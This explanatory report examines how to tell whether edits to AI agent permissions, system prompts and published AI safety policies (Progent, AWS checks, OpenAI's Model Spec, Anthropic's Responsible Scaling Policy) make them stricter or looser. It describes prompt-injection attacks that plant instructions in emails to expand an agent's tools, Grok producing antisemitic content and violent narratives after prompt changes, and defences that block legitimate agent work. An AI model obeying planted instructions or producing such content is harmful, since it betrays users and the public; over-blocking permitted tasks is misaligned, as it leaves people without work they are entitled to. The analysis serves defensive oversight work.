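Testing can reveal that an edit loosened the policy, but it can't prove that the edit loosened nothing. Two confirmed scenarios, one where the agent became stricter and one where it became more permissive, are enough to show that the two versions are "incomparable". Calling the edit "stricter" would require proof that no scenario became more permissive. A solver can prove this for Cedar rules, but not for a system prompt that a model reads, because the prompt gives the solver no formula to work on.

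### Edits that act beyond their own subject

Unlike a Cedar rule, which affects only the requests it matches, an edit to one part of a system prompt can change how the agent handles another part, because the model processes all the text together. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested this on an agent that scores how well a candidate's CV fits a job, from 1 to 5. The agent's instructions come from several files, or modules. They left the scoring module alone and changed the text around it in three ways. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 12 job descriptions three times with the original instructions and three times with each change, for 144 runs in total.

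| Change | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated 200-line module for judging recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Add an irrelevant job category to the shared rules | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Change headings, symbols and section order | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the extra job category had a detectable effect. It raised the scores for 8 of the 12 jobs, though not by enough to change any recommendation. Lin and Liu warn that ordinary tests would miss such a shift because these tests check only final decisions. They also warn that the shift could still add up over the thousands of decisions a deployed agent makes and distort any ranking based on the scores.

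The evidence is weak because the reported effect size implies a p-value of about 0.05 in an ordinary paired test, before correcting for the fact that three changes were tried. Lin and Liu also chose the CV score because it depends most directly on the table of job categories they edited, so the edit was somewhat related to what they measured. The experiment makes side effects plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

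Checking thoroughly for side effects is impractical in large systems. Lin and Liu calculate that one open-source agent platform with over 10,000 user-written skills has more than 50 million possible pairs of skills, and a side effect might appear only when three or more skills are combined.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) reports a larger effect from adding text. The researchers split a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3, an open model, refused 18% of off-topic requests with only the first paragraph, 75% with six, and 71% with all eight. The last two paragraphs apparently made the agent slightly more likely to answer off-topic requests. Since each paragraph added both length and new content, the experiment doesn't show which caused the changes.

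Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under system prompts of varying clarity. A vague prompt might only tell the model to prioritise safety, a clearer one stated when to refuse, and the clearest also said what to do in doubtful cases. Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse, but not reliably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An editor who spells out a safety rule to block more harmful requests should therefore expect the agent to refuse more harmless ones too.

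### Retesting after real prompt revisions

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change to a piece of software. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) adapted this practice to a coding agent, using 500 tasks and two real revisions that the agent's developers had made to its prompt. It divided the tasks into groups with similar agent behaviour and checked whether each group's failure rate rose. It did the same for two changes of model.

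| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls replace a strict text format | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |

The agent solved 29 fewer tasks with the new submission instructions, which renamed the command for handing in work and told the agent to submit only after it had finished all its reading, editing and testing. These changes look routine, and few reviewers would have predicted the drop.

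The number of groups that got worse probably overstates the harm. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure, in groups as small as five tasks. They also formed the groups so that the tasks in each had mostly succeeded or mostly failed before the change, and a group with no failures can only stay the same or get worse. Grouping is still useful for policies, because a reviewer could report separate results for refunds and customer data, which would show where an incomparable edit permits more and where it permits less.

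Fixed tests can miss changes that their designers didn't anticipate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an edit to the facts stored inside a model. A standard set of yes/no questions showed almost no change in the model's attitudes. But when the researchers compared longer answers from the original and edited models, they found that the edited model drifted into the politics of Belarus and Albania and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

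### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, is a public example of an edit having unexpected effects. On July 8, 2025, it began calling itself "MechaHitler" and praising Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, describes how Grok also made antisemitic remarks about a person's surname and wrote violent rape narratives when users asked for them.

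NPR linked this behaviour to an edit from the previous weekend, when xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. xAI removed that line on July 8.

xAI later blamed a different change. According to its own account, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, a software update late on July 7 accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. The company then ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, and named three:

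- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI says that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. It attributes particular importance to the line about tone.

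A reviewer who saw only the text could have predicted part of this. The line about offending people loosens the rules on any natural reading, although few readers would take it to permit praise of Hitler. The other two lines look like matters of style. They impose duties and don't expressly permit hateful content. They were dangerous because Grok was replying to posts, and a bot that matches the tone of every post will match the hateful ones too. The update also added a prohibition on promising to do things for users, so a reviewer who counted permissions and prohibitions might have called the change partly stricter.

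xAI's explanation is plausible but hard to check. Its account names the lines without giving the results of the experiments, and blaming an accident was more convenient than blaming a deliberate edit. Fortune (2025) had already noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers after the deliberate edit, and both changes could have contributed. To separate them, someone would need to run the same threads with each edit alone, with both and with neither.

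The New York Times ran a test closer to that design on Grok's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters put the same 41 questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

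### A new model under the same text

An agent's behaviour can also change when its underlying model changes, even if nobody edits its instructions. Kang and Hsu gave three open models the same persona, memory and rules. Some switches between models produced significantly different decisions and others didn't, so a team can't assume that a new model will behave differently or that it will behave the same. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner, who used hosted models to detect toxic comments. When the providers updated those models, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

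Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how strongly the choice of model and the type of system prompt were each related to the willingness to refuse, after allowing for the other factors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the choice of model scored 0.94 and the type of system prompt 0.29. But the 13 models ranged from a small open one to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so replacing a model with its direct successor would probably matter less than these figures suggest. The researchers also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

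If a team changes the model and the instructions on the same day, a simple before-and-after test can't separate their effects. The tester needs four sets of runs:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old text** | starting point | effect of the model alone |
| **New text** | effect of the edit alone | combined effect |

Editing the policy and changing the model together may have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. For example, the old model might treat "should avoid" as a ban, while the new one allows exceptions. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" would then loosen the agent's behaviour only under the new model.

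The team may also have limited time to run these tests. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release. After that, people outside the company can't run the old model on new scenarios and have only saved results to compare against.

### Whether the text or the behaviour is the policy

It is better to treat the text as the policy and the agent's behaviour as evidence of how a particular model reads and follows it. Customers experience the behaviour, but if the behaviour were the policy, the agent could never break it, because any violation would become part of it. People also need something they can read and approve before the agent acts.

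A change in behaviour can therefore have two causes. Suppose a new model pays a $700 refund that the old one refused under the same instructions. If the instructions say "a reasonable amount", the new model may just be reading them more generously, and the shop can narrow that reading by adding a figure. If they say "under $500", the model has broken the rule. Rewriting a clear rule may not help, so the shop should move the limit into permission software or go back to the old model.

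## Approving edits to a running agent's permissions

When permission software enforces a limit, a solver can compare the proposed version with the current one before an edit takes effect. The software can then apply the edit automatically if the solver proves that the new version permits nothing the old one refused, and send every other edit to someone with the authority to approve it.

| Result of the comparison | What happens |
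|---|---|
| Equivalent or stricter | The software applies the edit |
| Looser | A person decides |
| Incomparable | A person decides |
| Unknown, for example because the solver ran out of time | A person decides |

Edit (b) would need approval even though it lowers the ordinary limit, because it also permits some larger refunds. Any edit to a system prompt would need approval too, since the solver can't prove anything about it.

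The rule treats looser and stricter edits differently because wrongly loosening a policy usually does more harm than wrongly tightening it. If an edit wrongly blocks refunds, customers complain and the shop can restore the limit, but if it wrongly permits them, the money may be gone before anybody notices. This reasoning fails for tools that protect people, such as one that freezes a compromised account, so the shop should require approval before anyone forbids the agent to use them.

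Who proposes the edit also matters. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that does not record who wrote each rule can safely accept edits from others only if those edits allow nothing the policy currently refuses.

### How Progent updates permissions during a task

Progent, in which a model revises an agent's rules during a task, follows this approval rule. Shi and colleagues designed it to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Prohibitions override permissions, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

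A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. After each tool call, the model can propose an update in two steps:

1. It decides whether the call might make new rules necessary. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the call's result, so text planted in that result can't influence this decision.
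2. If an update might be necessary, it reads the result and writes a new policy.

Planted text can influence the second step, so the solver checks the proposal. For each tool, let Φ(v) be true when a policy allows a call with arguments v. The solver checks whether

Φ_new(v) ⇒ Φ_old(v) for all v.

Progent treats an update as a "narrowing" and applies it if, for every tool, the old policy allows every call that the new one allows. Otherwise it treats the update as an "expansion" and asks for approval. An update that allows exactly the same calls therefore counts as a narrowing, and one that allows some new calls but blocks some old ones counts as an expansion.

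Between one approval and the next, the permitted sets can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls every proposal the model makes, because the model plays no part in how Progent classifies them. But it doesn't make the remaining permissions harmless. An attacker might still persuade a shopping agent to choose a particular product from several that the user would accept, and Progent wouldn't stop this because the agent would make only permitted calls.

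In the example of the emailed to-do list, the model proposes adding several tools, including one for posting on Slack, a workplace chat service. These tools permit new calls, so the update needs approval. The model then restricts Slack messages to one recipient, Alice, and Progent applies this restriction at once. When the agent later tries to send an email, the policy blocks it. Progent returns an error message that repeats the user's task, and the agent then finishes the task.

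The approved update let the agent message people other than Alice, which the task did not require. The later narrowing removed this extra permission, but an attacker could have used it before then.

### What the approval step adds

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which also wrote the policies.

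In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore can't show how many attacks a careful approver would stop. A further test on AgentDojo varied the approval setting:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
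| Updates on, every expansion refused | slightly lower |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Attacks fell by 38.9 percentage points in the main test, and the initial policy accounts for 37.4 of those points. Refusing expansions could reduce attacks by at most one more point. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of approval either, because the reviewer could also correct the initial policy. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let the agent send money to just anyone.

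Attacks aimed at the update process, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval. Manual approval seems to add little protection on this benchmark, but the guarantee depends on it if a cleverer attack fools the model.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have had little to do. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) points out that just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. An agent with more open-ended work would probably need new permissions much more often.

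Real approvers may also be less careful than the ideal one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment where people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved actions one by one, while others first wrote four permission rules and then decided only the cases their rules left open. In an initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

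In an exploratory analysis, rule-writers approved an estimated 67% of the requests that reached them, compared with 40% for the same actions in the other group. The difference doesn't prove that writing rules made people more lenient, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and the initial sample had only 16 rule-writers. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an edit is safe because someone approved it.

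### Checks in commercial use

AWS has offered a version of the asymmetric rule for its cloud permissions since 2023. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) recommends that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and inspect the others more closely. One of the checks compares an edited policy with the existing version. In an example from *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets people start and stop only servers labeled with their own name. The new version drops this condition, so it fails the check.

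According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a pass means the new version allows no new access, while a fail means only that it "might" allow some. A team can therefore safely approve passing edits automatically, but some harmless edits will fail and go to a person for review.

Like Zelkova, the check can also compare the edited policy with a fixed limit, which AWS calls a reference policy. In AWS's example, the reference policy forbids only handing certain sensitive roles to other AWS services. A developer proposes two new permissions, one for using a sensitive role and one for deleting database tables. The comparison catches only the first, because the reference policy allows deletion. AWS catches the second with a separate list of critical actions. A comparison with the previous version would have caught both.

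The checks that AWS documents for updates to agent policies in AgentCore don't include a comparison with the previous version. AWS's *UpdatePolicy* lets administrators choose whether the software rejects an update when its analysis finds a problem or applies it anyway. The analysis looks for problems such as conflicting rules, redundant rules and rules that allow or deny everything.

Raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 would probably pass these checks, because the new rule is valid and conflicts with nothing. An emergency stop might fail them, because it denies everything. The checks help find mistakes, but they don't distinguish tightening from loosening. To do that, a team has to run AWS's open-source comparison tool itself.

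The comparison must also be compulsory. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes it as an optional step when editing a cloud policy in the web console. In AWS's longer example, the comparison is part of the release process. Software checks each proposed change and posts any failure as a comment where the reviewer will see it.

### When a tightening blocks legitimate work

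Automatic tightening is safe in that it gives the agent no new permissions, but it can still stop the agent from doing its job. Li and colleagues tested Progent on 60 tasks that require the agent to adapt its plan. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and give the agent more tools to choose from. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without Progent and 6.7%, or four tasks, with it.

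Li and colleagues explain that Progent incorrectly predicts which tools the agent will need, and that these errors build up until the policy blocks almost everything useful. The approval rule may make this worse, because the model can remove a tool without approval but needs approval to restore it.

Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, reran Progent with four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

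| Tasks and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |

On AgentDojo, Progent prevented most of the successful attacks with modest drawbacks. On AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points and the task completion rate by 55. Few companies would accept that trade-off for routine work, though they might if a single successful attack could empty a bank account. The low attack success rates without a defence may also be misleading, because newer models have probably learned to resist the well-known attacks that such benchmarks use.

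Zhang and colleagues' own system, ActGov, tests its rules on ordinary tasks and known attacks before deployment and then fixes them. It completed 60.0% of the AgentDyn tasks with the same model, but only 10.0% with rules developed on AgentDojo. Rules that work well for one set of tasks can be far too strict for another.

A shop can estimate how much disruption a stricter rule would cause before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to run a new rule on real requests without enforcing it. To test a $200 refund limit, the shop would add a rule in this mode that forbids refunds of $200 or more. The current $500 limit would stay in force while the software counted the decisions the new rule would change. A count of zero over several weeks would be reassuring, but the trial could miss refunds that happen only after Christmas.

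A trial like this delays the tightening, so during an attack the shop should apply the edit immediately and check afterwards for lost workflows, as with the quota edits. It also helps to tell someone about every automatic tightening, so they know what to restore if the agent starts failing.

### How small approvals add up

Comparing each edit only with the previous version can hide a large change. If a shop raises its $500 refund limit by 10% every month, each rise looks minor, but after a year the limit is about $1,570. Separate permissions can also combine. An approver might let the agent read customer files in March, forget about it, and let the agent send emails in June, so that it can now email the contents of those files.

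The shop should therefore also compare each new version with a baseline version that stays fixed until somebody reviews the whole policy. If the baseline changed with every approval, this comparison would only repeat the one with the latest version. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* allows an existing version of a policy to serve as the reference, so a team could run the same check twice, once against the latest version and once against the baseline.

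The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose the shop cuts its limit from $500 to $200 and an employee later proposes $400. The proposed limit is looser than the current $200 but stricter than the $500 baseline. The edit permits nothing the shop didn't originally accept, but the approver should still find out why someone cut the limit. If the reason was a wave of fraud, the old limit may no longer be safe.

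Permissions can change without anyone deliberately editing the rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found two proposals that update a policy based on which actions the user allows or denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates. In such a system, a user who approves one unusual refund might unknowingly permit many more.

*Trident* avoids this by keeping one-off approvals separate from rule changes. If the user approves a call, the agent may make that call once, and the software prompts the user again if the agent tries to repeat it. To change the rules, the user has to request an amendment and confirm the checked draft, and the software discards the amendment when the task ends. An administrator writes a root policy in advance. Neither the user nor the agent can change it, and nothing the user approves can go beyond it. In the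 paper's example, the root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three caterers on file.

A root policy limits drift, but it has to cover every task in the workplace, so one agent can still gain many permissions it doesn't need. *Trident* therefore also has a model write a narrower ceiling for each task. The software checks that the initial rules fit inside this ceiling and that the ceiling fits inside the root policy. It compares whole sequences of calls as well as single calls, which matters for limits such as "one payment" that apply across several calls.

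Progent also has fixed rules, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. No later update can restore a call that the generic policy explicitly forbids. But if the generic policy doesn't mention a call, the task's own policy decides, and it may allow the call. Shi and colleagues' claim that an agent can never do more than its generic policy allows therefore doesn't follow from their procedure. A company that wants to limit everything the agent can do would have to write the explicit prohibitions itself.

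### What the approver needs to see

An approver can't judge an edit from the word "looser" alone. AWS's cloud check adds a description and identifies the policy statement that caused the failure. This helps a developer find the line to fix, but a manager who doesn't read policy code needs a witness in plain language.

For edit (a), the software could report: "The agent could now refund $100 on a flagged account. The current policy blocks this." The largest newly permitted refund is more useful to the approver than an arbitrary witness such as −$7. For an incomparable edit, the approver also needs an example of an action the agent could no longer take. Under edit (b), the agent could now refund $999 with a manager's approval but could no longer refund $499 without it.

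A good witness can also help the approver improve the edit. In Progent's email example, the approver could have seen that the new policy would let the agent send a Slack message to someone other than Alice. They could then have asked for the recipient to be restricted to Alice before approving the update, instead of relying on the model to add that restriction later.

The approver should also know where the details came from. When *Trident* asks a user to approve a call, it shows every argument and marks those from untrusted sources. A $2,000 payment looks less routine if the amount comes from an email that an attacker could have written. The same label would be useful on a proposed rule, because an approver who sees that a new payee's name came from an incoming email can check it with the supplier before approving the rule.

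## Checking whether published AI safety rules have been weakened

Judging an edit is harder for people outside a company than for those who approve it. A journalist or regulator who suspects that an AI developer has weakened its safety rules usually has two published documents, perhaps a redline, and the company's explanation. The rules are in English, so a solver can't compare them directly, and terms such as "strong argument" can be read in several ways. But an outsider can still tell whether many individual changes make the rules stricter or looser by splitting both versions into provisions and comparing those.

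### Six questions about each provision

For each provision, the reviewer records who it binds, what triggers it, what it requires, what exceptions it has, who decides whether it applies, and what someone has to disclose. For example, the external review rule in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and its safeguards against them. Anthropic promises to publish these reports every three to six months.

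| Question | The rule on external review |
|---|---|
| Who does it bind? | Anthropic |
| What triggers it? | A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions |
| What does it require? | At least one outside reviewer assesses the report |
| What are the exceptions? | Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers to obey the law or protect its legal rights |
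| Who decides? | Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. Its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version omits too much |
| What must someone disclose? | The reviewer publishes its findings, without confidential details |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose Anthropic's board.

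A change to one of these entries often has an obvious direction. For a duty on the company:

| What changes | Never looser | Never stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | more parties | fewer parties |
| Trigger | more situations | fewer situations |
| Requirement | whatever meets the new one also meets the old | whatever met the old one also meets the new |
| Exceptions | fewer | more |
| Who decides | another party must agree before the company goes ahead | one of those parties drops out |
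| Disclosure | more | less |

When an edit replaces one decision-maker with another, a reader can't tell from the text whether the rule has become stricter or looser, because that depends on how each of them would decide.

The reviewer then uses the every-reading test to mark each change as definitely stricter, definitely looser, mixed (incomparable) or dependent on the reading. If the readings disagree, it helps to list their results, such as "no change or looser".

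A reviewer has to pair old and new provisions by what they do, because a reorganisation can move a rule to another chapter. If an old provision has no match, the reviewer should check whether another rule covers the same conduct before calling the provision deleted. Definitions need the most care, because changing one can alter several duties.

Marks for single provisions don't simply add up. If Cᵢ is all the conduct that complies with provision i, the conduct that complies with the whole policy is

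C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ,

where ∩ means that the conduct must belong to every set. If none of the sets grows, C can't grow either, so a revision that only tightens provisions can't loosen the policy. But when one provision loosens, the whole policy becomes looser only if the newly allowed conduct also complies with all the others. The reviewer therefore needs an example of that conduct and has to check it against the rest of the new document. One such example in each direction makes the whole revision mixed, even if nine provisions out of ten moved the same way.

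### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. The guidance is now grouped under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new version also adjusts some defaults and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. In it, OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

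The Spec gives its rules different levels of authority. Developers and users can't override root-level rules. Users can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction, and context alone can override guidelines. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a comparison of the old and new texts, and the table classifies the main changes it describes.

| Change | Direction |
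|---|---|
| The rule about controlling and communicating side effects moves from root level to user level | no change or looser |
| GPT must treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test, unless told otherwise | no change or stricter |
| GPT must not get round a restriction by delegating the task | no change or stricter |
| A new section requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown | no change or stricter |
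| "Love humanity" and "be curious" lose their own sections | depends on the reader |
| The explanation of root-level rules puts less weight on physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law | depends on the reader |

The red lines, the Spec's firmest prohibitions, are the same as before.

Moving the rule about side effects from root level to user level lets users waive it. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to free up disk space can now tell it not to worry about what else it affects. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Users could presumably already authorise particular side effects, such as deleting a named folder, but a general waiver seems broader. It matters more if some of the files belong to a colleague, who hasn't waived anything. The Spec's rules on harm might still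 protect the colleague, so the example shows that the whole Spec is looser only if those rules would also allow the side effects.

The three added duties can't make the Spec looser, but some may repeat requirements already in the old version. The new oversight section is the most likely to make the Spec stricter. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), it requires the model to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring or shutdown. If this adds any requirement and the waiver of side effects is also new, the revision as a whole is mixed, stricter in some respects and looser in others.

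The style changes are harder to classify. Removing a rule about format gives the model more freedom, but Cornelißen reports that, according to the changelog, style should now depend more on what users prefer. If a user has asked for plain paragraphs in earlier conversations and the model answers in bullet points, that answer might follow the old Spec but break the new one.

OpenAI's reason for the reorganisation is that its models are taking more consequential actions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that the models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec also limits how far the model may act on its own judgement. In one example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may suggest that the user reconsider, but it may not treat its guess about what the user will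 later want as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz calls the old version solid and considers the new one similar in philosophy and practice, but objects to particular changes. Loving humanity is not a matter of style, so OpenAI shouldn't have removed it under that heading. The old list of risks separated misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, while the new list puts both under failures that originate with GPT. The new root-level rule requires GPT to treat "side effects" as real but doesn't mention an action's direct effects. Many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in a hard case.

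The complaint about examples matters for telling whether an edit makes a policy stricter or looser. Five broad values can be read in many ways, and a well-chosen example rules out some of those readings. The angry email rules out the reading that helping people pursue their deeper commitments permits overruling them. An example with only one sensible answer doesn't rule out any reading that anyone held.

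### Five changes to Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic lists five changes from version 3.3:

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for automated AI research excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold should capture AI dramatically speeding up its own improvement | no change or mixed |
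| At least 200 employees get the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share that widely, and the company is growing | looser |
| A report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication | Staff can write thorough reports without last-minute additions | looser |
| The public version must disclose that redactions exist | The previous report already did so | stricter |
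| Several outside reviewers may each assess different sections | This clarifies the existing rule | no change or looser |

The second and fourth changes are enough to show that the revision is mixed, however the other three are interpreted. Anthropic can now give the complete report to 300 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, which version 3.3 didn't allow. It can no longer redact part of a published report without mentioning the redaction.

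The change about employees also weakens another safeguard. Anthropic points out that many employees will see the unredacted reports and can object if the public version hides too much, but fewer people can now make that comparison. A looser disclosure rule isn't necessarily less safe, though, because a leak of the most sensitive details could itself be dangerous.

The new coverage date lets Anthropic leave a model released 20 days before publication out of a Risk Report. A separate rule requires the company to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but a new model of similar capability could still be missing. The policy's introduction still describes Risk Reports as covering models "at the time of publication", so the document now gives two different dates.

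The rule about redactions shows why a reviewer should check changes to a policy's text separately from changes in practice. The previous report already disclosed its redactions, so nothing visible changed in July, but Anthropic can't now drop the practice without breaking or revising its policy. Splitting the review between experts helps when one section is about biology and another about computer security. However, it might mean that no single reviewer sees the whole argument, including assumptions in one section that another relies on.

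### How one threshold works in two directions

The change to the research threshold looks like the most technical of the five and has the most complicated effect. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. The July revision changes the second condition. Progress must now reach, or be expected to reach, both twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before such help.

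In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Suppose chips become scarce and progress would fall to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall rate is no higher than before the shortage. Under version 3.4, this doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the trend might just continue, with AI offsetting the slowdown each year.

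If the old wording already excluded this case, the edit changes nothing. If it didn't, fewer models now count as "highly capable", and the results depend on where that term appears:

- **External review becomes rarer.** Anthropic must arrange a review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a highly capable model, so a narrower definition loosens this duty.
- **A duty to delay can apply more often.** Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Suppose Anthropic's model meets even the narrower definition, while its closest rival's meets only the broader one. Under the broader definition, the rival has such a model and the duty doesn't apply. Under the narrower one, Anthropic is alone in the lead and may have to delay.

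A reviewer who looked only at the threshold would have called the edit looser. A reviewer can see the second effect only by checking each provision that uses the definition. It arises because the duty to delay depends partly on competitors *not* having such models.

A critic might also ask why Anthropic is adjusting its research threshold now. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Redefining a threshold as models approach it can look like changing the rule to avoid crossing it, but it can also be a sensible response to finding the old definition unclear. Anthropic describes this threshold as difficult to define in measurable terms.

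### Comparing with an older version

Comparing version 3.4 only with version 3.3 misses the largest change, which came with version 3.0 in February 2026, so a reviewer should also compare it with an older version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. The policy requires delays mainly when Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched.

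The newer policy is looser on the central commitment, but it adds duties that version 2.2 didn't have, including regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The overall comparison is therefore mixed, but the two changes are very different, because a company can publish an excellent report about a risk and still take that risk.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

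One argument against the change is that it puts less pressure on the company to build safeguards quickly. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to force developers to work urgently on reducing risks. A company that can't train its next model until the safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them. It has less reason to hurry if it has only a goal it may miss or a duty that depends on competitors. GovAI worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and add nothing in return. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. But GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow.

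Anthropic's new roadmap is meant to preserve some of the old pressure. Its goals aren't binding, but Anthropic will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower the goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders can check whether an edit lowers a goal, but only Anthropic knows whether it was made for that reason.

Earlier revisions show why an outsider might want more than assurances. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a three-month deadline for some evaluations by three days. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the affected group may well be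 small, but it definitely made the standard looser.

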